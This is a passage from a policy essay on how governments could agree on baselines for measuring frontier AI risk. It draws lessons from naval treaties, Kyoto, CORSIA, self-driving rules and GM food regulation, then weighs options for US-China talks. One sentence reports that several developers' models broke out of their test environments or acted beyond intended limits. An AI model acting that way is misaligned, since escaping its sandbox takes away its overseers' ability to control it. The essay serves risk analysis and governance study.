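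With this baseline, the governments did not have to argue about how many ships each needed. Every country could have cited a long coastline, a distant colony or a dangerous neighbour as a reason for more. The baseline also favoured the countries already ahead. The United States made the plan easier to accept by offering to give up the most, 30 of the 66 ships. Half of those were still under construction and, if finished, might have given it the strongest navy in the world.

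The delegates then had to agree on what existing strength meant. The Americans counted an unfinished ship in proportion to the work already done on it, while the Japanese argued that a ship was not a warship until it could fight. In a hypothetical case, the leader has 10 finished ships and 10 half-built ones, and the follower has 7 finished and 4 half-built. The follower has 70% of the leader's strength if only finished ships count, but 60% (9 to 15) if each half-built ship counts as half a ship.

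Japan was asking for 70% of American strength. Its naval planners believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would have to be about 50% larger than the defending fleet. The American fleet would be only 43% larger than Japan's if Japan had 70% of its strength, but 67% larger if Japan had 60%. The planners therefore thought that the way unfinished ships were counted could decide whether Japan was able to defend itself.

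The battleship *Mutsu* caused particular trouble because Japan said it was complete, while the American plan listed it as unfinished and due for scrapping. Japan kept the *Mutsu* and scrapped an older ship, the United States finished two more modern battleships, and Britain built two new ones. Japan accepted 60%, and the three countries promised not to strengthen their bases on many Pacific islands, which made an American attack much harder. Hughes had known that Japan's government would settle for 60% if it had to, because American codebreakers were reading its telegrams.

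The three countries signed the treaty in February 1922, along with France and Italy, which accepted smaller shares. The ratios for capital ships lasted until the end of 1936. Meanwhile, the navies competed to build cruisers, because the treaty limited cruisers' size but not their number. Many Japanese officers never accepted the 60% ratio. Japan won better terms for some smaller ships in 1930, later demanded equality, and in December 1934 gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

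The promise about Pacific bases probably did more to win Japan's acceptance than any argument that 60% was fair. But the agreement kept Japan behind however much its economy or ambitions grew, and a rule that held each country to its present level of AI capability would have the same weakness.

A model still in training resembles a half-built battleship, and negotiators would have to decide whether to count it too. But a battleship is much easier to inspect because it takes years to build and sits in a shipyard, while a company can train a model in months without outsiders knowing. Tonnage was also a reasonable measure of a fleet's strength. AI has no equivalent unit, so the measured gap between two countries depends heavily on the choice of test. Also, once people have downloaded an open-weight model, a government cannot scrap it as a navy can scrap a battleship.

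### Kyoto's base year

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol used 1990 emissions as the baseline for most industrialised countries, setting their targets as percentages of that year's level. Russia's target was to keep its average emissions in 2008–2012 at or below the 1990 level. But its emissions had fallen by about a third after the Soviet economy collapsed soon after 1990. Over the five years, Russia built up a surplus of nearly six billion tonnes of emission allowances, which the protocol allowed it to sell. A country that bought them could emit more without Russia emitting any less.

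This was predictable, because most of the fall had already happened when governments chose the base year. The surplus gave Russia a reason to join. After the United States withdrew in 2001, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, so accepting the flawed baseline may have been part of what it took to have an agreement at all. The base year stayed in use, but the surplus lost most of its value. In 2012, governments restricted the use of old allowances in a second period, several likely buyers promised not to buy them, and Russia declined to take a target for that period.

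A fixed baseline for AI risk could produce a similar windfall. Suppose a country promises to keep its risk of a biological attack at or below the 2026 level, and the police then break up the only group that was planning one. The country's total risk falls for reasons unrelated to AI, so it could allow more dangerous models without breaking its promise. Russia's surplus could be checked because fuel statistics give a fairly good measure of national emissions, but nobody could audit a surplus in a catastrophe risk allowance in the same way.

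### Aviation and the missing year

In 2016, the members of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, created an offsetting scheme called CORSIA. It requires airlines to pay for emission cuts elsewhere when emissions from international flights rise above a baseline. Governments set the baseline at average emissions for 2019 and 2020, which nobody could calculate yet.

The pandemic then stopped most international flights in 2020. ICAO (2020) explained that including that year would lower the baseline and make airlines offset more emissions even though they were flying less. Gordon-Harper (2020) reports that the airlines' trade association, IATA, asked for a change. S&P Global (2020) reports that IATA had estimated that leaving out 2020 could save the industry $15 billion, and that the European Union's governments also supported using 2019 alone. On 30 June 2020, ICAO's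 36-member council agreed to use 2019 alone for the pilot phase, 2021–2023. AIN's *IATA, Green Lobby at Odds over New Baseline for Corsia* (2020) reported that environmental groups deplored the decision.

The change applied only to the pilot phase, so governments argued about the baseline again in 2022. AirInsight reports that IATA and another industry group still opposed including 2020. The ICAO Assembly settled on 85% of 2019 emissions for the years 2024–2035. ICAO's *Report of the Executive Committee on Agenda Item 17* (2025) sets out the formula, which until 2032 works like this:

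airline's offset = airline's emissions × (E − B) / E

E is the year's total emissions on the routes the scheme covers, and B is the baseline. Airlines owe nothing if E is below B. In the table, emissions are set at 100 for 2019 and are assumed to have fallen to 40 in 2020, roughly the fall the pandemic caused, instead of growing to 104.

| Baseline | Level | Share to offset if emissions are 80 | If they are 100 | If they are 120 |
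|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 2019 and 2020, without a pandemic | 102 | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Average of 2019 and 2020, with the pandemic | 70 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| 2019 alone | 100 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| 85% of 2019 | 85 | 0% | 15% | 29% |

The table helps explain why people disagreed about whether the 2020 change weakened the scheme. The EU Council, as S&P Global reported, said the change was crucial for keeping "a similar level of ambition". It was judging the change against a counterfactual 2020 without the pandemic, which is what governments had expected in 2016. By that comparison it was right, and in the example the 2019 baseline is even slightly stricter than the one the original rule would have produced. Critics could instead apply the original rule to the real 2020, which makes the 2019 baseline look far more lenient.

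A critic quoted in Genicot's *CORSIA, EU takes a position in favour of 2019 as baseline period* (2020) predicted that airlines would probably have nothing to offset until 2023 or even 2025. Emissions stayed below the 2019 level throughout the three-year pilot phase, so airlines had nothing to offset in that period. The 85% baseline is stricter, but its effect is modest. The campaign group Transport & Environment calculated in *UN body ICAO hails empty goal and cheap offsetting scheme* that airlines would offset only 22% of international aviation emissions in 2030. It put the cost at €1.70 for a passenger flying from Europe to the United States, compared with €2.40 in its earlier estimate for the original baseline.

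Until 2032, the scheme requires every airline to offset the same share of its emissions, however fast it has grown. Suppose total emissions have reached 120% of their 2019 level and two airlines each emit 2 million tonnes a year, but one has doubled its emissions since 2019 and the other's are unchanged. Each must offset about 583,000 tonnes. If each instead had to offset its emissions above 85% of its own 2019 level, the growing airline would offset 1.15 million tonnes and the other only 300,000.

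The shared formula therefore benefits airlines in fast-growing markets, much as a common AI baseline would benefit a follower that is catching up. From 2033 to 2035, an airline's own growth will count for 15% of the calculation, so the two airlines in the example would have to offset about 668,000 and 541,000 tonnes.

Other features made CORSIA easier to accept. The same obligations apply to every airline on a route, so a country that joins doesn't put its own airlines at a disadvantage there. Participation is voluntary until 2027, and the number of participating countries has grown from 88 in 2021 to 130 for 2026. From 2027, some of the poorest and smallest countries will still be exempt unless they volunteer.

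The rules also allowed for changes, through a safeguard against unreasonable costs, which the council used in 2020, and a required review every three years. ICAO reports that at the 2025 assembly, China proposed using these reviews to revise the baseline again, and Pakistan raised concerns about its cost to developing countries. The committee that considered their papers recommended keeping the 85% formula.

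Governments could similarly promise to measure AI risk against the best open-weight model available on some future date. This might be easier to negotiate than a baseline that uses existing models, because nobody would know yet which country it favoured. But an unexpected event could make the baseline much stricter or looser than intended. When the pandemic lowered CORSIA's baseline, airlines facing higher costs quickly asked for relief. If an unusually dangerous open model appeared just before the AI baseline date, the baseline would rise instead. Developers would have little reason to complain about a looser baseline, so governments would need another reason to correct it.

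CORSIA also had the advantage that airlines can measure the fuel they burn, so governments that disagreed about which baseline year to use could still calculate what each choice would cost. With AI, governments would first have to agree on an estimate of the risk in the baseline year.

### A careful driver, in numbers

Regulators of self-driving cars chose a competent and careful human driver as the baseline. UN Regulation No. 157 sets safety rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which can steer, accelerate and brake on motorways without the driver's constant attention. In the text published by UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the negotiations, a system poses an unreasonable risk if it increases the overall risk compared with "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". The regulation took effect in January 2021 and applies to 57 parties, according to the United Nations. They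 include the European Union, Britain and Japan, but not the United States or China.

An alternative would be to count how often automated cars crash, but serious crashes are rare per mile driven. The *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* from the Japanese carmakers' association JAMA (2026) cites an estimate that demonstrating safety with 95% confidence would take about 11 billion miles of driving. Testers might have to repeat the driving after changing the system. They can use simulations instead, but then they need to specify what a careful driver would have done.

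The regulation compares the automated car with a simulated careful driver in three dangerous situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead swerves away to reveal an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. If the simulated driver could have avoided the collision, the automated car must avoid it too. If the simulated driver could not, the regulation classes the collision as unpreventable, although automated cars are expected to avoid some of these too.

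UNECE guidance describes two simulated drivers. One has a fixed reaction to another car cutting in. It notices the cut-in once the other car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. It then takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and reaches a deceleration of about 7.6 metres per second squared 0.6 seconds later. It brakes only if the cars would otherwise collide within two seconds.

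Suppose this driver is travelling at 60 km/h and another car cuts in ahead at 40 km/h. The gap shrinks by about 6.4 metres in the 1.15 seconds before the driver starts to brake, and by another 3.6 metres while the driver slows to the other car's speed. The driver therefore needs a gap of about 10 metres when the other car drifts too far from the centre of its lane. If the gap is 12 metres, the collision is preventable and the automated car must avoid it. If the gap is 8 metres, the collision counts as unpreventable.

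The other simulated driver predicts whether the two cars' paths are likely to cross, and brakes harder when the danger is greater. It also takes 0.75 seconds to react, but it can begin reacting before the other car has moved 0.375 metres. Its maximum deceleration is 6 metres per second squared.

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both simulated drivers on 38 real near-crashes from an American study that had recorded volunteers' driving. In each, another car cut in and the volunteer braked in time. The researchers removed the volunteer's reaction from the recording and let each simulated driver respond instead.

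| | Fixed reaction | Anticipates danger |
|---|---|---|
| Near-crashes in which it braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Braked later than the real driver | 27 | At most 10 |
| Median timing compared with the real driver | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

Only 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash if nobody had braked, so the fixed-reaction driver crashed in an eighth of those. The anticipating driver sometimes seemed too cautious, and in one event it braked for a car two lanes away. The volunteers were younger than American drivers in general, and the researchers thought the volunteers were probably closer to average than to especially careful. An especially careful driver should have reacted earlier than the volunteers did, which makes the fixed-reaction driver look even worse.

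The sample is small and covers only one of the regulation's three situations. It also includes only cases in which the human avoided a crash, though this probably matters little, because only three of the 685 events originally selected were crashes. The study gives good reason to doubt that the fixed-reaction driver is careful, but it can't show how often using that driver as the baseline would lead regulators to approve an unsafe car.

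The choice between the two simulated drivers affects whether an automated car is held responsible for a collision. In each of the three crashes, a car compared with the fixed-reaction driver would be excused for a collision that a real person had avoided, while a car compared with the anticipating driver might be held responsible for one that no human could have prevented. Two manufacturers could both truthfully say that their cars matched a careful human driver, even though they had used different standards.

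The negotiators had disagreed about how to test the systems. *UN Regulation No. 157*, a page on the vehicle-rules tracker GlobalAutoRegs, lists separate papers that Japan, the European Commission's research centre, Germany and industry groups submitted within a few days in January 2020. The regulation now contains both a simulated driver whose background JAMA describes and one for which the Commission's research centre provides software. Including both let the parties keep a common standard without choosing between them.

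### One phrase, several methods

In June 2026, governments extended the careful-driver standard to fully automated vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports that these vehicles must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (2026) explains that governments voted on identical rules under two agreements because the major car markets do not all belong to the same one. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals, so a manufacturer can get a car approved in one country and sell it in the others. The United States, China and Canada voted under a 1998 agreement, which does not require countries to accept one another's approvals.

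The version for the 1958 agreement is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) issued a notice of it on 30 July, and it will take effect unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object within six months, by the end of January 2027.

According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the new rules rely more on the manufacturer's written argument that the vehicle is safe, audits of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring on the road than on pass-or-fail tests. A proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they had applied it and would allow for national differences. They could use a simulated driver, assess the vehicle's behaviour in another way, or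 combine methods, and the guidance would not treat any one method as better.

Governments have not adopted this guidance yet. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest likely date for adoption. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China told a meeting in January that its national rules would follow the global draft but add more detailed requirements.

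The careful driver became a common baseline partly because everyone understands the idea and it does not explicitly favour one country's cars. The phrase appears in both the 2020 and 2026 regulations, but the numbers behind it remain open to dispute. Chinese and American officials both supported the new rules, but neither country has to accept the other's judgement that a particular car meets them.

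Some AI assessments also compare a model with human performance, but the analogy with driving works better for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes. Researchers could use 38 real near-crashes to check whether the simulated drivers behaved like people, but no similar collection exists of nearly successful biological attacks. An automated car also usually replaces the human driver on a trip, so it can lower the total risk by driving more safely, whereas a new AI model does not replace the people who might misuse it.

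### Food with a history of safe use

Food regulators faced a similar problem in the 1990s, because they had never proved that most ordinary foods were safe. People had just eaten them for a long time. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the joint food-standards body of two UN agencies, made this experience the baseline for genetically modified (GM) food. Its *Principles for the Risk Analysis of Foods Derived from Modern Biotechnology* (2003) states that the level of safety society accepts for many foods reflects their history of safe consumption.

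Assessors compare a GM food with its "conventional counterpart". Codex Alimentarius (2003) defines this as a related organism or variety, or its products, known to be safe from common use as food. For a GM soybean, it would usually be a closely related ordinary soybean. Assessors look for differences in nutrients, toxins and allergens, including unintended ones, and judge whether any of them make the food less safe, but they do not have to show that it is free of all risk.

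The definition also guards against baseline drift. Codex specified that, for the foreseeable future, assessors would not use GM foods as conventional counterparts. A developer therefore cannot compare a new GM soybean with an earlier GM soybean and then use the new one as the baseline for the next. American medical-device rules do allow such chains of comparison.

The baseline helped exporters of GM crops, including the United States, because they did not have to meet a safety standard that had never been applied to ordinary food. It also gave more cautious governments a reason to demand detailed evidence about every difference from ordinary food. Codex Alimentarius' *Guideline for the Conduct of Food Safety Assessment* (2003) leaves out environmental risks and animal feed, which made agreement easier because governments did not have to settle those arguments first.

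The European Union put the same comparison into its own law in 2003. It defines a conventional counterpart as a similar food produced without genetic modification and with a well-established history of safe use. But the European and American rules differ greatly in what happens before and after the comparison:

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Developers are responsible for safety and usually consult the Food and Drug Administration voluntarily | Every GM food needs official authorisation |
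| Who decides | Mostly the developer, unless the food contains an additive that needs approval | The European Commission, after a scientific assessment and a vote by national governments |
| Labels | Compulsory disclosure for many GM foods only since 2022 | Compulsory since the late 1990s, with an exception for small accidental traces |

The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU's slow approvals of GM foods at the World Trade Organization in 2003, the same year that Codex adopted its principles. In 2006, a WTO panel found that the EU had unduly delayed approvals. The panel did not decide whether GM foods were safe, so most of the disagreement remained.

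The countries also disagreed about whether one government should rely on another's assessment. Shipments often contain traces of a GM crop that the exporting country has approved but the importing country has not. According to a Codex Alimentarius task force paper, the United States proposed guidance in 2006 for crops that at least one country had found safe under the Codex method. The European Community was more interested in sharing information through a better database. Codex later published guidance for assessing such traces, but importing countries kept the power to decide whether to allow them.

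The Codex baseline has lasted for more than 20 years, perhaps because it settles so little. It specifies what assessors should compare, but governments decide who must provide the evidence, how much uncertainty to accept and whether to require consumer labels. Similarly, two governments could use the same baseline for an AI model and agree that novices succeed twice as often with the model's help as with internet search. One could still let the developer decide whether to release the model, while the other required official approval.

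AI models have no good equivalent of the ordinary soybean with which a GM soybean is compared. Open-weight models are themselves the kind of product whose risks assessors want to measure, and people have used the most capable ones for only a short time. Using them as the baseline would be like comparing each new GM food with earlier GM foods, which Codex ruled out. Internet search is closer to a conventional counterpart because it has a longer history and contains no AI if assessors remove the AI-written answers. But it can serve as a baseline only for misuse, not for loss of control.

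## Could states agree on a baseline for frontier AI?

American and Chinese companies build the most capable AI systems, so a common baseline would have little value unless both governments accepted it. Their officials held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. The governments began a new dialogue in 2026, but its published results contain almost nothing about how to measure risk.

### Where the talks stand

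Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The first session was held in September during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security.

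Xi visited Washington a few days later. The leaders agreed to set up a channel for such notices and to continue the dialogue in November, but *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments published almost identical descriptions of the dialogue, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The main difference is that the American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese text uses "AI".

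Bessent came closest to discussing measurement in a speech on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That could include the choice of baseline, although the article doesn't mention one. China's public summary of the September agreement did not list testing as a topic (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

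Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). According to Xinhua's account, republished by Xiong (2026) in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control. Xinhua's account does not mention testing. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

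Officials using the incident channel have to know which incidents are serious enough to report, but EconoTimes found no public definition of these. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, suggested in Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) that the governments agree on a way to classify incidents. They could do this without a baseline, because they would be judging how bad an event was rather than how much one model had added to the danger.

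Shared incident records could still improve estimates of loss of control, for which assessors have no control group. If both governments counted their tests and every case in which a model broke out of its test environment, they would know how often one early step towards a catastrophe occurs. Both countries would have had cases to report in 2026. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot that broke out or acted outside the intended limits of their tests. But either government could leave out its most embarrassing cases, and the other would have trouble noticing.

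### A date before modern AI

A common baseline could take at least five forms. States have not agreed to any of them, although companies and researchers already use or recommend versions of several.

Governments could agree to compare every model with the technology of a particular year, as OpenAI did with 2021 and Anthropic with 2023. Countries with leading developers would give up the most, because assessors would count everything their companies had added since that year. Other countries would give up little, unless regulators used the same baseline to block open models they depend on.

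Governments could check each other's results by repeating an uplift trial with an internet-only control group, but each would be testing different people. They could instead adopt the control group from one trial as a permanent baseline. In the largest laboratory trial so far, five of the 76 people without AI completed the core tasks, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 2% to 15%. If 12% of a later group succeeded with a new model, governments could disagree about whether that was a sixfold increase or no increase, depending on which end of the range they used.

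This baseline becomes outdated because people and the internet keep changing while the control group's results stay the same. It also doesn't help with loss of control, where the governments would still have to estimate the whole risk.

### A frozen set of open models

The governments could instead choose a few open-weight models that were available on an agreed date and compare all later models with them. Most of the capable open models are Chinese, so the United States would have to accept a baseline that left out the danger from earlier Chinese releases. That might be awkward for the administration, since AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that its treasury secretary talks of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. The agreement would need to state that the reference models are familiar but not presumed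 safe, unlike the ordinary soybean that food regulators use as a baseline.

China would also give something up by agreeing to a frozen baseline, because assessors would then count everything that later models added. Under a rolling baseline, each Chinese open model makes the next one look less dangerous.

The models in the reference set never change, but people learn to do more with them. Suppose a reference model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks in 2026. By 2029, with better tools, the same model solves 30%, and a new model solves 50%. The new model's lead is 30 percentage points over the original result and 20 over the retest. The 30-point lead includes the effect of better tools, so it suits an estimate of how much the danger has grown since 2026, while the 20-point lead isolates what the new model adds. If governments didn't specify which lead they meant, they could report different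 figures from identical tests.

A frozen set can also become too weak to be useful. If the reference models fail every task in a hard test, assessors can't calculate how many times better a new model is. The set doesn't help much with loss of control, or with models that a government keeps for its own use.

### A set that changes on a schedule

Updating the set every January would keep it close to what attackers can currently use. The main drawback is baseline drift, and the timing of the updates would create odd incentives. If two equally dangerous open models came out, one in December and the other in January, the first might exceed a limit on added risk while the second added none, because the updated set already included the first. A country with powerful closed models would also benefit whenever someone published an open model of similar ability, because its models' marginal risk would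 fall.

Statisticians face a similar problem with price indices because the goods people buy change over time. When they switch to a new basket, they measure it alongside the old one and link the results. Governments could do the same with sets of AI models. Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 0.30% with the 2026 set, 0.38% with the 2027 set and 0.45% with the 2028 set, and a new model raises it to 0.50%. The new model adds 0.05 percentage points to the current risk. Adding the 0.08 and 0.07 points from the two updates gives a total rise of 0.20 points since 2026. A regulator could use the 0.05 figure to judge the new model and the 0.20 figure to track the total change in risk.

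Either government could check the test scores behind those links by running the models in both sets. They could still argue at every update about which models to admit, as governments have argued repeatedly about aviation's baseline. An automatic rule would help, such as admitting any open model that beats the existing set by an agreed margin. But the governments would have to choose the tests, and the choice would matter because a model that leads in hacking may trail in biology. An updated set would have the same gaps as a frozen one for loss of control and secret models.

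### Several baselines together

If governments reported several baselines side by side, each could keep the one it preferred and would lose only the option of publishing the most convenient figure by itself. This would address the inconsistency that Alaga and Chen found in developers' reports. It might also suit two governments that, as the German Marshall Fund puts it, have different priorities, politics and business models.

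An agreement to report risk against several baselines would stay useful over time because governments could replace one baseline while continuing to report the others. How easily one government could check another's results would depend on the baseline. Governments would still need an absolute estimate of the risk from loss of control.

The weakness is that a rule needs one answer, and as the earlier examples showed, the same model can be within a limit when its risk is measured against one baseline and over it when measured against another. Governments could agree to publish all the figures and let each country decide which to act on, much as they agreed on how to compare genetically modified foods but not on who should approve them.

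### A ceiling instead of a baseline

Governments could avoid having to agree on a baseline by limiting absolute danger. Raman and colleagues recommend limits on absolute capability, and the red lines from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI work similarly. Bessent described an agreement of this kind after the Shenzhen meeting, saying both sides accepted that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That rule applies whatever the other country has built, and neither side had to estimate a probability to accept it.

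A ceiling on capability would be harder to accept, because the leader would reach it first and have to stop while the follower caught up. Sedensky (2026) reports in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up. Lim and Kok report that Beijing objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. A ceiling above the leader's current level would address China's objection but not the American one.

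Nobody can inspect a probability of catastrophe directly, so governments would probably have to limit an ability they could test, such as completing a simulated cyberattack without help. They would then have to agree on the number of attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in 40% of ten-attempt tests and 92% of fifty-attempt tests. Two governments using different numbers of attempts could therefore reach opposite results on the same model without either making a mistake.

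In principle, a ceiling can cover loss of control. It can't limit the combined risk from many models that are each just below it, so governments would also need a cap on the total. They would have to revise both as defences improved or deteriorated.

### Running the same models

Of these options, those that use open-weight models are the easiest to put into practice. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, downloaded Chinese models and ran them on its own servers. Any state with enough computing power could do the same, and Chinese testers could do it with American open models such as gpt-oss. To check that they had the same model before starting, two governments could compare short digital fingerprints calculated from their copies, which would almost certainly differ if even one parameter did.

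Shared reference models would also help governments separate differences between models from differences between testing laboratories. If two governments test the same reference model and the same new model, but one gives both models better tools, a gap between their scores for the reference model would suggest that their testing methods differ.

| | Reference model | New model | Difference | Ratio of the odds |
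|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government A | 25% | 40% | 15 points | 2 |
| Government B | 20% | 33.3% | 13.3 points | 2 |

The odds of success are the chance of solving a task divided by the chance of failing. Government A measures odds of 1/3 for the reference model and 2/3 for the new one, while Government B measures 1/4 and 1/2. The governments disagree about every score but agree that the new model doubles the odds. If they had tested only the new model, they might have spent months arguing about whether its success rate was 40% or 33.3%. The correction is imperfect because some tools help one model more than another.

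Exchanging results for public models might also be politically easier than exchanging results for closed ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told EconoTimes that cooperation could start with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Downloadable models' scores on public tests fit that description. To begin the testing exchange that Bessent expects, each government could test the same two or three models, and they could then compare results. Britain and the United States have already tested a Chinese model together, though as allies they trust each other more.

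### Closed models, secret tests and filters

A government testing a closed model depends on the developer for access, and sometimes on the developer's government. The American order of June 2026 showed how quickly foreigners can lose that access. Each country could test its own companies' closed models and publish the scores, but the other country would have to trust them. Even a government with access to the public version couldn't easily tell whether the developer had changed the model during the test.

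Test questions are a different problem, because developers can train their models on any that are public. If the governments instead share secret questions about weapons or hacking, each may learn what the other knows and fears. In Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat, argues that talking to China about AI helps the United States understand China's vulnerabilities, and even how to exploit them. A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to share as little as possible.

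The governments could make limited use of secret questions by exchanging cryptographic fingerprints of them before a test and publishing the questions afterwards. This would show each government that the other had not replaced inconvenient questions after seeing the results, but not that the questions were fair.

States would also have to agree on whether to test models with their safety filters on or off. A country whose closed models serve as the baseline may prefer to keep the filters on, because its rival's open model then seems to add more risk.

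### A specimen entry

An invented example shows what a government might publish for a single model.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and unit of assessment | X, one open-weight model, tested with its refusals removed |
| Date of assessment | 1 March 2027 |
| Catastrophe and period | A cyberattack that cuts power to a million people for a week, within one year |
| Number of attempts | 20 a year, with or without X |
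| Open reference models | A and B, as published by 1 July 2026, tested with their refusals removed |
| Rival's reference model | C, a closed model, as of 1 March 2027 |

Assessors estimate that an attempt has a 0.01% chance of success with only internet search, 0.03% with A and B, and 0.04% with X. With 20 attempts a year, the yearly risk is approximately 20 times the chance per attempt, so X raises it from 0.20% to 0.80% in a world without other AI. The assessors repeat this calculation for each baseline, assuming that X can do everything A and B can.

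| Baseline | Risk without X | Risk with X | Added by X |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI: people with internet search but no AI-written answers | 0.20% | 0.80% | 0.60 points |
| Frozen open-weight set: A and B | 0.60% | 0.80% | 0.20 points |
| Rival: A, B and C, with C's public filters on | 0.68% | 0.82% | 0.14 points |
| Rival: A, B and C, with C's filters off | 1.20% | 1.22% | 0.02 points |

Suppose the government of X's home country says the model adds 0.02 percentage points, and a rival government says it adds 0.60. Readers of the full entry can see that the two governments could agree about what X can do despite the thirtyfold gap, and that C's filters alone account for a sevenfold difference. The last row describes attackers who have obtained C without its filters, so the 0.14 figure is more relevant for ordinary criminals.

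The entry would also expose a disagreement about attackers. If the rival government thinks X would attract ten more attempts a year, it would put the risk with X at 30 × 0.04% = 1.20%. Compared with A and B, X would then add 0.60 percentage points instead of 0.20. No test of the model could settle the disagreement, but the two governments would at least know to compare intelligence about hackers instead of rerunning benchmarks.

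The entry would also change if assessors judged a country's open models together rather than one at a time. If one country had produced A, B and X, assessors would have to remove A and B from the baseline. The second row would then match the first, and the three models together would add 0.60 points.

States could still disagree about whether 0.14 points is acceptable, or whether another developer would have published a similar model a month later. The entry also leaves out X's benefits to defenders, and the risk of losing control of X would need a separate absolute estimate. The numbers could be badly wrong, so a real entry should give a range for each.

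Governments could fill in only part of such an entry today. The joint British and American assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 compares the model's test scores with those of an earlier open model and of American models without filters. It had no comparison group of people working without AI and no estimate of the number of attacks, so it gives no figures for risk.

### When the decision comes first

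A sceptic would say that none of this matters, because governments decide what they want to do and then choose a baseline that supports it. A government could quote 0.02 points to justify releasing X, or 0.60 points to justify banning it. An agreement that approved both baselines would only make these excuses look more legitimate.

The diplomacy of 2026 partly supports the sceptic. Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026) reports that on the day Trump met Xi in September, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". He took this position before the new dialogue could produce any shared assessment. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought that military and economic competition made substantial cooperation unlikely soon. Aviation is a closer parallel, because the airlines asked for a new baseline when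 the old one was about to cost them money.

But this is evidence that governments and companies have motives to choose convenient baselines, not that estimates never affect decisions. Aviation's later baseline was stricter than the pilot phase's. CAISI also committed to a set of tests before it saw DeepSeek's results, which an agency looking only for a convenient answer would have had little reason to do.

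Disclosure can also help when governments have chosen their baselines cynically. If a government publishes its estimate of 0.02 points along with the reference models and filter settings, rather than just saying that X adds "minimal risk", critics can download A, B and X and repeat part of the work. They can also point out that most criminals don't have an unfiltered copy of C. A government could start doing this on its own, without a treaty.

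Disclosure would work better if governments named the baseline before testing and, whenever they changed it, also published the result under the old one. A government that switched from the frozen set to the unfiltered rival baseline would then have to publish two estimates of X's added risk for the same unchanged model, 0.20 points under the old baseline and 0.02 under the new one.

The reply is weaker for closed models, which outsiders can't test without permission, and it doesn't work for a government that publishes nothing. But if a government published such entries for several years, outsiders could test the sceptic's claim by checking whether its baseline changed whenever its policy did.
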